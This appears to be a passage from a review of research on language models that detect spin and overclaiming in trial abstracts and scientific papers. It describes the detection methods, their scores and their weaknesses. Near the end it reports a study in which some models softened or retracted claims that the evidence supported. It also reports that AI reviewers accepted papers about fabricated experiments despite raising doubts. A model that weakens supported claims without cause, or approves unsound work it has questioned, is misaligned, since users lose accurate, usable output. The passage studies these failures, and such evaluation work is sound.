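The most elaborate check is for outcome switching, which means changing a trial's planned outcomes so that the report favours the treatment. In one of their examples, the primary outcome was overall survival. The conclusion reports that more patients had their tumours completely removed, "although it failed to demonstrate a survival benefit". The program handles it as follows:

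1. It extracts the primary outcome ("overall survival") from the article and, where possible, from the public registry where researchers record their plans.
2. It extracts the outcomes that the abstract reports, here the rate of complete removal and "survival".
3. It compares the meanings of the phrases and matches "overall survival" with "survival". If it had found no match, it would have warned that the primary outcome was missing.
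4. It notices that the primary outcome comes second, in a clause beginning with "although", and flags a possible focus on secondary outcomes.

Some readers would consider that conclusion fair because it openly states that survival did not improve, so there is good reason to leave the decision to a person.

The other two checks are simpler. One searches for claims that two treatments are similar, then for words such as "noninferiority" that would show the trial was designed to test this. The breast-cancer abstract's "as effective as" should trigger it. The rewritten version's "not more effective" might not, since it means only that A is no better than B, not that the two are similar. The other check searches for statements about improvement within one group.

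Koroleva and colleagues give scores for each step but none for detecting spin as a whole. The F1 was 0.88 for extracting primary outcomes, 0.79 for extracting reported outcomes and 0.90 for matching them. A check that needs all three steps would succeed about 64% of the time, given the sensitivities in the paper and assuming the steps fail independently. Many of the failures would be false alarms, because an outcome that the program overlooks appears to be missing.

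### Asking a language model whether an abstract has spin

A general-purpose model can be asked directly whether an abstract contains spin. Yun and colleagues tried this with 22 models on the 60 abstracts from the 2014 trial, half of which contained spin. Average accuracy was 0.67, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at 0.97, followed by GPT-4o Mini at 0.85. Specialist biomedical models averaged 0.63 and comparable general models 0.64, so extra training on medical text didn't seem to help. All these models are now old, so the best result is more informative about current models than the average is.

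Perlis (2025), in *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 Turbo a definition of spin and a list of categories from a classification developed for systematic reviews, not individual trials. The model assessed each of the same 60 abstracts four times. It caught all the spin (100% sensitivity) and correctly identified 91% of the versions without it, for a total of 230 correct answers out of 240.

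Perlis's confidence interval for sensitivity, 98% to 100%, is too narrow. It treats four answers about one abstract as independent tests, but a model that gets an abstract right once will probably get it right again. The test contained only 30 different abstracts with spin, and catching all 30 is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as about 88%.

Perlis then ran the model on 663 abstracts of trials and meta-analyses from three leading psychiatry journals, and it flagged 296 (44.6%) as having possible or probable spin. The rate was 43.5% for trials and 49.3% for meta-analyses, and it fell between 2013 and 2023. Perlis acknowledges that false alarms may have inflated the total. If the model wrongly flags 9% of abstracts without spin and misses none with it, the true share *p* satisfies *p* + 0.09 × (1 − *p*) = 0.446, which gives about 39%. But there are good reasons to doubt this correction's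 assumption that the error rates from cancer trials also apply to psychiatry.

### Recognising spin without resisting it

A model that can identify spin when asked may still be influenced by it when rating a treatment. Yun and colleagues gave the models the same rating questions the clinicians had answered in 2014. On average, spin raised the models' ratings of the treatment's benefit by 3.38 points, compared with 0.71 for the clinicians. Every model's ratings changed more than the clinicians' did, even when the model was good at detecting spin.

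For example, two abstracts describe a trial that tested whether adding "intervention A" to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix, would find more precancerous changes. The spun abstract highlights a "clinically meaningful" rise in the detection rate, from 11.4% to 14.4%, among women with mildly abnormal test results. The rewritten abstract gives the rates for all the women, 19.9% and 21.8% (P = 0.143), and concludes that the addition was not more effective. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit 7 out of 10 after reading the spun abstract and 3 after reading the rewritten one.

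The two versions differ in evidence as well as wording, so a careful reader could reasonably rate the one with spin higher. A difference of zero therefore wouldn't be the right target, but this doesn't explain why models reacted more than clinicians, who had read the same texts. The difference also doesn't show which rating was wrong. Some of the 3.38 points may have come from models taking the flat "not more effective" in the rewritten abstracts too literally, rather than from believing the spin.

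Yun and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the effect. Giving the model the correct label for whether an abstract had spin cut the average difference from 3.38 to 1.94. Using the model's own earlier answer as the label cut it to 2.59. Asking the model to look for spin and rate the treatment in the same prompt worked best, cutting it to 1.14. For the colposcopy trial, this method lowered GPT-4o Mini's ratings from 7 and 3 to 4 and 2.

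These results were weaker on a second set of 150 abstracts, from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, which GPT-4o had rewritten without spin. The difference started at 1.99. Correct labels reduced it to 1.05, but the models' own labels left it almost unchanged at 2.00, and looking for spin first helped only somewhat. Both methods that work without correct labels did worse on this larger set, and they matter most because nobody supplies correct labels in practice.

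The models also wrote plain-language summaries of the 60 original abstracts, suitable for a ten-year-old. In separate runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o Mini and OpenBioLLM 70B then rated the treatments from the summaries alone. Benefit ratings were 2.47, 3.59 and 4.32 points higher for summaries of spun abstracts than for summaries of unspun ones, depending on the model, so the spin evidently survived the rewriting. How much it would mislead people is uncertain, because no patients read the summaries and the models' ratings are easily swayed. Yun and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the summaries had made the spin worse.

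### Comparing the conclusion with the whole abstract

Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, test for spin indirectly. They ask a model whether a trial met its primary outcome, first showing it only the abstract's conclusion and then the whole abstract. If the conclusion suggests success but the whole abstract shows failure, the conclusion may be misleading. This method is attractive because the question has a right answer. Two people who labelled 250 cancer trials as positive or negative agreed on 97% of them, a much higher rate than is usual when readers judge spin.

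OpenAI's o1 model judged 92% of the trials correctly from the conclusions alone and 97% from the titles and abstracts. Ten trials fitted the suspicious pattern. In six, the conclusion didn't mention the primary outcome. One conclusion reported an improvement in a subgroup, and another mixed primary and secondary outcomes without saying which was which. The other two were false alarms. Their conclusions correctly stated that the standard treatment had done better, but the model misidentified it as the new treatment.

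For comparison, one of the researchers read ten randomly chosen trials that the model had correctly classified as negative. Seven of their conclusions made the failure clear or mentioned only the negative primary outcome. These judgments weren't blind, because the same researcher had sorted the suspicious trials. Both groups are also very small.

The method probably misses most spin. It correctly flagged at most eight of the 104 negative trials. If spin were half as common in these trials' conclusions as in the 2006 sample, about 30 would have it. A conclusion such as "survival did not improve, but the drug is a promising option" would not be flagged, because it reports the primary outcome accurately before exaggerating.

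The number of flags also depends on how often the model wrongly classifies conclusions as positive. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-3.5 Turbo did this for about 22 conclusions, compared with about 12 for o1. A still stronger model might infer that a conclusion that never mentions the primary outcome is probably hiding a failure. It would then answer "negative" both times and leave the misleading conclusion unflagged. Koechli and colleagues suggest that editors ask more directly whether the conclusion makes the primary result clearly recognisable.

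### Switched outcomes

In *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026) returned to one step of DeSpin's check for outcome switching. Their system decides whether two phrases, one for a planned outcome and one for a reported outcome, refer to the same thing, which takes some medical knowledge. For example, "log HbA1c" matches "glycaemic control" because HbA1c is a blood test that measures blood sugar. But a planned outcome of "pain severity and knee range of motion" doesn't match a reported outcome of "pain", because range of motion is missing.

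The study used four small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A program compared the probabilities each model gave to "Yes" and "No" as its next word, instead of reading its written answer. The program then applied the threshold that had given the highest balanced accuracy on a small set of examples. The final answer was a majority vote of three models.

On 2,496 pairs, the vote had an F1 of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.90. Only 21% of the pairs matched, so a program that always answered "different" would have an accuracy of 0.79. Older BERT models trained for this task reached F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.90, but on a version of the data that still contained duplicates. Ajdovec and colleagues did the work in 2024 and 2025 and tested no large model, so their result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

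They also started from outcomes that someone had already extracted, and extracting reported outcomes was DeSpin's weakest step. The error rate for pairs also differs from the error rate for trials. Judging from the published scores, the system wrongly accepted about 7% of non-matching pairs as matches. Suppose an abstract omits its primary outcome and reports five others. The system compares the missing outcome with each of the five, and one false match is enough to hide the switch. If the errors were independent, this would happen in 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%, of such abstracts.

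The system can also explain its answers. The researchers found more than half of the explanations useful, but about one in ten contained invented information.

### One small set of abstracts

The two best detection scores, 0.97 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 95.8% for GPT-4 Turbo, come from the same 60 texts, which cover only 30 cancer trials in two versions each. Agreement between Yun and Perlis is therefore weak evidence that models can detect spin in general. Research on switched outcomes has a similar problem, because DeSpin's matching step and the 2026 study both rely on one collection of outcome pairs labelled by a single person.

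The models may also have seen the 60 abstracts in training. The originals are published, and the rewritten versions are publicly available as a supplement to the 2014 trial. Hiding the drug names makes an abstract harder to recognise but leaves its distinctive numbers in place. Even a model that hadn't memorised the labels could find it easier to tell the versions apart if the original wording were more familiar than the rewritten wording.

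Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.97 on Yun's first set but no more than 0.71 on the second, where GPT-4o Mini had the highest accuracy, at 0.77, and GPT-4o came second, at 0.71. The drop is somewhat concerning because memorisation could explain it, but so could the different medical fields or the quality of the rewriting. If GPT-4o left some spin in its "clean" versions, a model that correctly detected it would be marked wrong.

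Memorised trial results would cause the opposite problem for Koechli's method. A model that recognises a well-known trial from its conclusion may have been trained on text reporting that the trial failed. It would then give the right answer despite the misleading conclusion, and the method would miss the spin.

A more basic weakness of the 60 abstracts is that all 30 trials had non-significant primary outcomes, so a favourable conclusion was always suspect. A model could score very well without looking at the results, by answering "spin" whenever the conclusion favoured the new treatment and "no spin" otherwise. The same rule would fail badly in a psychiatry journal, where some treatments work and their abstracts rightly say so. We don't know whether GPT-4 Turbo followed this rule, and the test couldn't have revealed it. A better test would include abstracts whose favourable conclusions are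 justified.

### What the abstract leaves out

Some kinds of spin can't be detected from the abstract alone. Chiu and colleagues describe 43 reports of wound-care trials that had no clear primary outcome. At least one non-significant result appeared in the main text of 32 reports, but in only 12 of the abstracts. Someone who read only the other abstracts couldn't tell whether any non-significant results had been left out.

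The examples from Lazarus and colleagues show the same limit. "Well tolerated" looks acceptable until one learns that 11% of the patients stopped treatment because of adverse events. In another abstract, the writers described a retrospective study as prospective, meaning planned before they collected the data. A reader could discover this only from the full article.

Sometimes even the full article isn't enough. If researchers change the primary outcome before they write the paper, the abstract and the main text will agree, and only the protocol or registry entry will show the original plan. DeSpin was designed to download registry entries for this reason. Yun, Perlis and Koechli's team gave their models no more than a title and an abstract, so the models could detect conclusions that conflict with the reported results, but not results that the writers had left out or replaced.

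### From trial abstracts to model-written text

Some of this work applies well to model-generated text. The classification covers errors that models also make, such as presenting an association as a cause or extending a result to patients outside the study. The distinction between low and high levels of spin is also useful, since models often drop a source's hedges.

The detectors transfer less easily, because they rely on the fixed form of a trial abstract. DeSpin first finds the sections headed "Results" and "Conclusions". Koechli's method needs a separate conclusion to test against the rest of the abstract. Both need a primary outcome. A chatbot's answer may have none of these, and a sentence such as "fulvestrant works as well as anastrozole" gives no outcome, interval or P value. A checker would have to find the original trial to determine whether the sentence was spin. The difficulty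 is greater outside medicine. Koroleva and colleagues point out that many fields have no equivalent of a trial outcome, and they expect a spin detector to work only in the field it was built for.

None of these studies tested a detector on model-written summaries that people had labelled for spin. Yun's experiment comes closest, but it measured how summaries changed other models' ratings, not whether a detector could find the sentence containing spin.

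Koechli's comparison looks like the easiest method to adapt. A checker could show one model only the chatbot's summary and another only the trial's results, ask both whether the trial met its primary outcome, and flag the summary if the answers differ. The summary wouldn't need section headings. For the breast-cancer trial, a summary that repeats "at least as effective" might well produce a "yes", while the results, with a P value of .43, should produce a "no".

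However, the same check would pass a summary containing the claim "Treatment A was not more effective", since both answers would be "no". Spin by definition favours the treatment, so spin detectors are not designed to catch overreach in the other direction. Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022) reviewed abstract conclusions from trials with non-significant results and found that misinterpretations, such as treating a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect, were common. In the 60 reference abstracts, sentences of this kind are labelled "no spin", so a model trained on those labels would learn to accept them.

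## Can a language model judge how far a claim exceeds its evidence?

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish a slight exaggeration from a large one. "Treatment A works better than comparator B" and "Treatment A is the best treatment for breast cancer" both go beyond the figures from a trial comparing A with B, but the second goes much further, and an editor with limited time would want to fix it first. A language model can take both a claim and its evidence as input, so in principle it can estimate how far the claim exceeds the evidence.

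An estimate of how far a claim exceeds its evidence has to combine several things, including certainty and breadth. "Works better" is too certain, while "the best treatment for breast cancer" is also too broad, since the trial compared only two drugs in one group of patients. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, uses labels instead of a number. Its judge gives each reviewer's sentence about a paper's novelty one label for whether the evidence supports it and another for whether it is "accurate", "overstated" or "understated". Separate labels are useful because evidence can support the direction of a claim but not its strength. The "understated" label also covers claims that are weaker than the evidence warrants, which a scale from "well stated" to "overstated" would miss.

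### A score from 0 to 1

*RIGOURATE* uses a scale of this kind, from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). The project collected 872 machine-learning papers submitted to the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS, along with their public peer reviews, and processed them in four steps.

1. Eight language models read each abstract and introduction and voted on which sentences stated the paper's own central claims. This produced 10,641 claims.
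2. The models searched the body of each paper for sentences, tables and figures that supported each claim.
3. Each model scored every claim against this evidence, first without any peer review and then again with each review of the paper.
4. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, learned to predict the scores from about 160,000 examples.

The search for evidence favours the claim because the prompt asked for sentences that support it. The search could therefore leave out a caveat such as "we tested only two datasets" before any model gave a score. Peer reviews can partly correct this, because a reviewer may have complained about the missing datasets.

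Adding a review raised the scores by only 0.028 on average. Among claims that had first scored below 0.3, 73% went up, and among those above 0.7, 79% went down. The paper interprets this as the reviews calibrating the models. But regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, since extreme first scores are partly due to chance and second scores tend to be closer to the average. Scoring the claims twice without a review would show how much of the change comes from the reviews.

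To test the trained scorer, the project compared its scores for 1,063 claims with the average scores from the eight models. The main measure was the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which requires two sets of scores to match in value as well as in order:

CCC = 2*r*σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

Here *r* is the ordinary correlation, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets, and μ₁ and μ₂ are their means. Suppose a judge scores every claim 0.2 too high, and both standard deviations are 0.2. The correlation is 1, but the CCC is only 0.08 / 0.12, or about 0.67.

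| Scorer | CCC | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 0.323 | 0.428 | 0.237 |
| GPT-5-mini, untrained | 0.493 | 0.587 | 0.204 |
| Ovis2-34B, untrained | 0.493 | 0.509 | 0.154 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on text | 0.529 | 0.593 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on text and images | 0.578 | 0.649 | 0.153 |

Training improved the small model so much that it outperformed much larger ones. However, an average error of 0.15 is still too large for ranking claims of similar strength. The scorer could probably distinguish a claim at 0.1 from one at 0.8, but not one at 0.4 from one at 0.5.

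In a demonstration, the researchers took one claim from a paper on how language models represent sentences and rewrote it at several strengths, leaving its evidence unchanged. The trained scorer gave 0.1 to a version that began "Our observations suggest" and 0.85 to one that began "We formally prove". Its written explanation for the high score was that the evidence contained experiments but no proof, which suggests that it had used the evidence. However, a scorer that gave high scores to words like "prove" regardless of the evidence would have ranked the versions in the same order. A more informative experiment would keep the sentence the same, weaken the evidence and check whether the score rises.

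### Labels made by language models

The main problem with these results is circularity. The "correct" scores are averages of scores from eight language models, so a CCC of 0.578 measures how well the trained scorer imitates those models. One of the eight is from the same family as the scorer, Qwen3-VL. If all eight make the same mistake, the scorer will learn it and the test will count it as correct. Shared mistakes are plausible because models tend to read generics more broadly than people do, which could push all eight scores in the same direction.

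The project left out each of the eight models in turn to check whether any one had too much influence. The overall average never moved by more than 0.02, so no single model dominates the results, but this check can't detect an error that all eight share.

Checking the models' scores without circularity requires comparing them with human ratings, and this comparison was small. Two doctoral-level researchers rated 30 claims on a five-point scale, and their ratings agreed fairly well with the models' scores (Krippendorff's alpha 0.62). This is encouraging, because the models evidently measure something that people recognise as overstatement. But the 30 claims came from across the full range of scores, and claims that differ widely are easier to agree about than claims that are nearly alike. The single figure also doesn't show how well the two researchers agreed with each other, which would indicate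 how much better a model could do.

The choice of papers may also have made the task easier. To reduce noise, the project kept only papers that all the reviewers had given the same overall score. This probably left out many papers whose claims experts dispute.

### Planted overclaims and natural ones

A researcher who writes the overclaims deliberately doesn't need labels. *SCIENTIST CREW* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) uses this method to test part of a system in which 30 AI agents turn a folder of research results into a finished paper. One agent writes a "ledger" of the claims that the results support, with the scope and strength of each. Another agent, the claim auditor, checks the draft against the ledger, the figures and the statistical tests.

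Nguyen and Bagci took one finished paper, widened six of its claims beyond the evidence, and ran the auditor three times. It caught all six in every run and raised two false alarms in 57 checks of unaltered sentences. Both false alarms concerned explanations of why a method worked. The paper argued for these explanations but had not measured them, so a careful co-author might also have objected.

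Detecting six out of six planted claims is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 54%, and repeating the test on the same six adds little information. The claims were also easy to refute by looking at the results. One edit changed "not significant at 20% noise" to "significant at every noise rate". Another changed an admission that the method had not been compared with any rival to a claim that it "outperforms existing noise-robust methods".

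Natural overreach looked quite different. Two people checked five finished papers by hand, two from this system and three from a single AI agent. They found one wrong number among 618, but five overreaching sentences among 179 claims. One abstract stated that "Label noise lowers the accuracy of linear classifiers", where label noise means wrong labels in the training data. The study had tested only one linear classifier, logistic regression. Its results don't contradict the broader claim, which may well be true.

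The auditor had approved a similar sentence while the system was writing that paper. It matched the sentence to a ledger entry about logistic regression, which the results supported, and accepted the wider wording. When Nguyen and Bagci ran the same auditor on the finished paper without the ledger, it flagged the sentence. The ledger had made the auditor more lenient, because a true but narrower claim was enough for it to approve the broader one.

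In response, they also listed in the ledger what the study did not test. For example, the entry "linear classifiers" has a note that the study tested only logistic regression. The table compares three checks on the five papers.

| Check | Overreach caught (of 5) | Acceptable sentences flagged (of 173) |
|---|---|---|
| Original auditor | 3 | 24 |
| Auditor with a list of untested cases | 4 | 21 |
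| Program that searches for the listed terms | 2 | 12 |

The improved auditor has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 88%, but only four of its 25 flags were right, because overreach was rare. Nguyen and Bagci acknowledge that they wrote the new rules after seeing the human labels, so one additional catch is weak evidence that the rules work. The idea is still good, because a study's limits are easier to record while looking at the data than to work out later from the prose, but the method can't catch a broader term that nobody listed.

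Planted errors may be better for training a judge than for testing one. Poliakov and Shvai (2025), in *MisSynth*, warn that artificial examples are often formulaic, so a model trained on them may learn to spot artificial errors and miss real ones. They therefore had a model generate examples of faulty reasoning from real scientific articles and used them to train LLaMA 3.1 8B. Its F1 score for naming the type of error in real health misinformation rose by more than 35 percentage points. But the task was easier than detection, because each test example spelled out the faulty reasoning that a judge would normally have to find first.

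### Naming the missing step

Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *MISSCI*, ask a model to do that by writing out the assumption that would connect a study to a false claim. They treat the claim as the conclusion of an argument. The study supplies a true premise, which doesn't support the claim by itself. The model has to supply a "fallacious premise" that would complete the argument. In one of their examples:

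- **Claim:** Hydroxychloroquine is a cure for COVID-19.
- **True premise:** A study found that chloroquine reduced infection with a coronavirus.
- **What the claim ignores:** The study used cell cultures.
- **Missing step:** Results in cells carry over to people.

The model must also name the fallacy, which here is the "fallacy of composition", the assumption that what is true of a part is true of the whole. The argument is missing another step, because the study used an earlier coronavirus, not the one that causes COVID-19.

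This approach has an advantage over a score because a reader can decide whether to accept the missing step. In the breast-cancer trial, concluding "at least as effective" from the figures means assuming that a rate up to 14% higher on A would still count as "as effective". A doctor can judge whether that is acceptable. Concluding "not more effective" means treating a non-significant difference as no difference, which is a familiar mistake. Unlike a spin detector, the method therefore works for claims that sound modest as well as for enthusiastic ones.

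Glockner and colleagues took 184 false claims from the fact-checking site HealthFeedback and identified 435 gaps between the claims and the studies they cited. On the test portion, GPT-4's first answer named an accepted fallacy for 32% of the gaps, and it got at least one right for 57% of the claims. People who read a sample of the missing reasoning steps GPT-4 wrote found 67% to 87% of them plausible, depending on the prompt, but only about half were both plausible and correctly named. Human annotators also found the fallacies hard to name, and their agreement was only 0.52. For example, confusing a virus's spike protein with the one a vaccine produces can count as "false equivalence" or "ambiguity". The reasoning steps GPT-4 writes seem more useful than the fallacy names it gives them.

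Every claim in that collection was false, so the results don't show what a model would do with a sound one. The follow-up, *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024), includes a preliminary test on true claims. Models found a fallacy in 85% to 99% of the false claims, but also in 78% to 99% of the true ones. The models had to say which fallacy applied and weren't asked whether there was one. Almost any conclusion from a study also needs some extra assumption, so a detector would have to decide whether that assumption is reasonable. The same problem arises with unstated inferences in conversation.

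The follow-up also tested models as ordinary fact-checkers, using passages from the studies that the false claims had misrepresented. Of 84 such claims, GPT-4 called 3.6% true when given no evidence and 27.4% true when given the passages. For Llama 3 8B, the figure rose from 8.3% to 44.4%. The models had probably seen fact-checks of many of these claims in training, but the passages seem to have influenced their answers more. This is a serious weakness in a judge of overreach, because an overreaching claim nearly always comes with evidence that appears to support it.

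In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) gave the same 84 claims to newer models. GPT-5 rejected 75% of them when given the full study and detailed instructions, compared with 33% when given only a short prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected at most 45%. These figures may understate how well the models did, because "not enough information" counted as a failure. That answer is defensible when the claim is about a cure and the study tested cells in a dish, since the study alone neither confirms nor refutes the claim.

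GPT-5's reasoning matched that of the human fact-checkers for only 32% of the claims. But when Ghafoor and colleagues examined 158 separate lines of reasoning from GPT-5, they accepted 82%, including many that the fact-checkers had not used. A model can evidently find good objections that an expert didn't mention, so a test that accepts only the expert's reasons would underrate the model. The same circularity affects this result, though, because GPT-5 was one of three models that decided whether the new objections were relevant and sufficient.

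### Papers that are convincing but unsound

A judge that reads only the paper has to assume the reported evidence is real. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had a language model write papers about experiments that never took place, then had three other models review them. The reviewers accepted between 32% and 82% of the papers, depending on the papers' style and the acceptance threshold. They often questioned a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough for acceptance. When asked only to separate fabricated papers from real ones, the models had an accuracy between 45% and 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

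The reviewers were o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, which are now old, and they couldn't check data or code. An overstatement score also can't reveal fabrication, because even a perfect judge would give a 0 to a paper whose invented results fully support its conclusion.

### Running the code

In machine learning, a checker can sometimes test the evidence itself. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that extracts a paper's claims and checks them against earlier research and the paper's own derivations, code and experimental design. It also runs the code where possible, and counts the result as evidence only if the dataset, measure and model match those in the claim. It then labels each claim supported, flawed, questioned (the authors might be able to explain the problem) or unverified.

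Yue and colleagues tested FactReview on 300 papers with claims that people had labelled. Their main measure, "false support", is the share of flawed or questioned claims that a system labels as supported. It was 6.8% for FactReview, 15.3% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex with the same instructions, and 29.6% for a single prompt to a language model. FactReview also approved slightly fewer of the sound claims than Codex (77.6% against 81.7%). On a more lenient setting, it did better than Codex on both measures, with 10.4% false support and 84.7% of sound claims approved, so its advantage isn't only due to strictness.

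Running code reduced false support less than checking the experimental design, which requires only careful reading. Only 28 of the 300 papers had code, 14 of those completed an experiment, and eight produced usable evidence. Removing the code step raised false support from 6.5% to 8.0% on the 28 papers with code, while removing the design check raised it from 6.8% to 12.7% across all 300.

A paper about generating 3D city scenes from written instructions credited one component with the largest improvement in quality. In its own results, however, removing that component worsened a standard error score by 4.49 points, while removing a different one worsened it by 15.38. A reader could catch this overclaim without running the code. The paper also claimed that written instructions controlled the scenes, and the single-prompt judge labelled this claim as supported. But when FactReview ran the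 code with "university campus" and then "industrial district", the program passed identical descriptions to the part that draws the scene.

The system's language model judges whether each piece of evidence is sufficient, but a simple program applies fixed rules to choose the final label. On the standard setting, a claim counts as supported only if at least two thirds of the relevant checks found sufficient evidence and no contradiction or mismatch in scope remains. When Yue and colleagues had a language model apply the same rules to the same evidence, false support rose from 6.8% to 12.4%. The reviewers in the fabricated-paper experiment similarly raised concerns and then accepted the papers anyway. Language models seem better at noticing a problem than at changing their verdict because of it, which is a good reason to leave the final step to a program.

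The labels cover every kind of flaw, so the 6.8% is not an error rate for overreach alone. Annotators also started from a list of claims that FactReview had extracted, which may have favoured the system, although they corrected the list and added missing claims. In a separate study, graduate students with reviewing experience labelled the claims in 36 of the papers without seeing FactReview's output. For claims that both had extracted, the students and FactReview agreed on the label only 61.5% of the time. The students left more than half of their claims unverified.

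## What happens when models are told or trained to avoid overclaiming?

Developers can try to reduce overstatement by instructing a model to be careful or by rewarding careful answers in training. Both methods can cause the opposite error, needless qualification, in which the model weakens or withdraws claims that the evidence supports. Instructions can also have unpredictable effects. Asking some older models to avoid inaccuracies when summarising abstracts seemed to make them generalise more, whereas recent GPT models weaken claims in response to similar requests.

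### The defensive writing study

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, define defensive writing as narrowing or questioning a claim when nothing in the material the writer was given supports doing so. They took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so no chatbot had helped to write them. They asked twelve models to revise each paragraph so that it "holds up under peer review", giving them only the paragraph and a note on where in the paper it came from.

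The first measure is the number of ungrounded qualifications per 100 words. These are statements that the results do not show something, doubts that the original paragraph doesn't raise, and vague limits such as "in the evaluated settings". A hedge detector would count every caveat, but this measure mostly excludes those already in the original. The second measure records what happens to each original claim in the revision. A claim is "softened" if the revision makes it more tentative or limits it to the tested settings, and "retracted" if the revision denies that the original claim holds or has been shown.

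Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, coded each text without being told who had written it. When the researchers planted sentences of known type in the paragraphs, it flagged 97% of the ungrounded qualifications and 6% of the other sentences. The table combines the results for all four kinds of paragraph (novelty, contributions, analysis of results, and discussion). The authors' original paragraphs had 0.04 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words.

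| Model | Qualifications per 100 words | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.08 | 14% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.07 | 15% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.14 | 20% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.10 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
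| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

GPT-6-astra stands out on every measure. It added about one ungrounded qualification per 100 words, more than 20 times the authors' rate. Comparing the models isn't entirely fair, because GPT-5.1 and later versions ran with high reasoning effort while Claude Opus 5.5 ran without extended thinking. But in a separate experiment with the same request, Opus used extended thinking and its rate was still 0.11, compared with 0.77 for GPT-6-astra.

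### Which requests trigger it

When the researchers asked the models only to polish a paragraph, none of the twelve added ungrounded qualifications. Their rates of such qualifications ranged from 0.02 to 0.06, about the same as the authors' own. The models' caution therefore depends more on the request than on a fixed style. The next table shows how the wording of the request changed GPT-6-astra's treatment of the authors' claims.

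| Request | Softened | Retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% |
| Maximise the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
| The same, with a warning that reviewers are harsh | 33% | 5.8% |
| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33% | 9.5% |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |

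The request to maximise acceptance raises the same stakes as the other requests that mention review, but it had much less effect, so anticipated criticism seems to matter more than the wish to succeed. The prompt doesn't need to mention a reviewer, since the plain request for accuracy produced almost as much retreat from claims.

The last row is the most useful for designing prompts. The instruction "as strongly as the evidence warrants" should discourage both overclaiming and underclaiming, and it halved the retractions, but GPT-6-astra still softened nearly a third of the claims. The evidence was elsewhere in the paper, so the model had little basis for judging how strong the claims should be.

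The effect was stronger when a model first criticised the paragraph as a reviewer and then revised it to answer its own criticism. After one round, GPT-5.5 had retracted 10.8% of the original claims, GPT-5.6-sol 18.3% and GPT-6-astra 25.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 retracted 1.2%. One paper claimed that its network "has better stability properties", and the revision said "we therefore do not claim" this. Some retraction was reasonable, because the instructions asked the models to address the criticism and ruled out new experiments. After three rounds, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length.

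### Were the changes justified?

A qualification that a single paragraph doesn't support may still be right, because the authors may have overclaimed. To check this, Liao and colleagues had two doctoral students read the full papers and judge 58 claims that GPT-6-astra had revised to address a reviewer's likely concerns. The students didn't know which model had written the revisions or what it had been asked to do. Both found that 48 of the 58 claims had changed, and they agreed that 28 of the changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary.

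| What both students concluded about the original claim | Changes | Both: warranted | Both: unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated or contradicted by the paper | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Supported by the paper | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| An interpretation the results neither confirm nor refute | 15 | 6 | 4 |

The students disagreed about the status of the other claims or did not put them in a shared category. The perfect scores in the first two rows are less impressive than they look, because anyone who considers a claim overstated will usually approve of a weaker version. The types of claims that were changed are more informative. Twenty of the changes were to overstated or contradicted claims and only four were to supported ones, so much of what looked like timidity was correction.

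One warranted retraction concerned a method for explaining a model's outputs. The authors had written that the method worked better on some datasets because those datasets were simpler. GPT-6-astra replied that the comparisons did not separate text length from other differences between the datasets, and the full paper never separates them either. In another case, the authors had concluded that the journal eLife's plain-language summaries simplify more than others. GPT-6-astra wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". The paper's readability scores did support the authors' conclusion, but GPT-6-astra hadn't seen those scores.

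Of the 58 claims in the check, 46 were chosen because the automatic coder had marked them as retracted, so the sample shows what kinds of claims GPT-6-astra challenges but not how many sound claims it leaves alone. The sample also provides little evidence about softening, which was far more common than retraction. The coder may also have overcounted retractions, since both students called only 18 of the changes retractions.

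The added qualifications did worse than the retractions. The students examined 60 of them, 36 by GPT-6-astra and 12 each by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Both students judged 36 of the 60 redundant, meaning they were not wrong but gave a careful reader no new information. Both judged 16 warranted and three wrong. Because at least 16 of the 60 were useful, the count of ungrounded qualifications is an imperfect measure of needless caution.

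### The judge that had to be set aside

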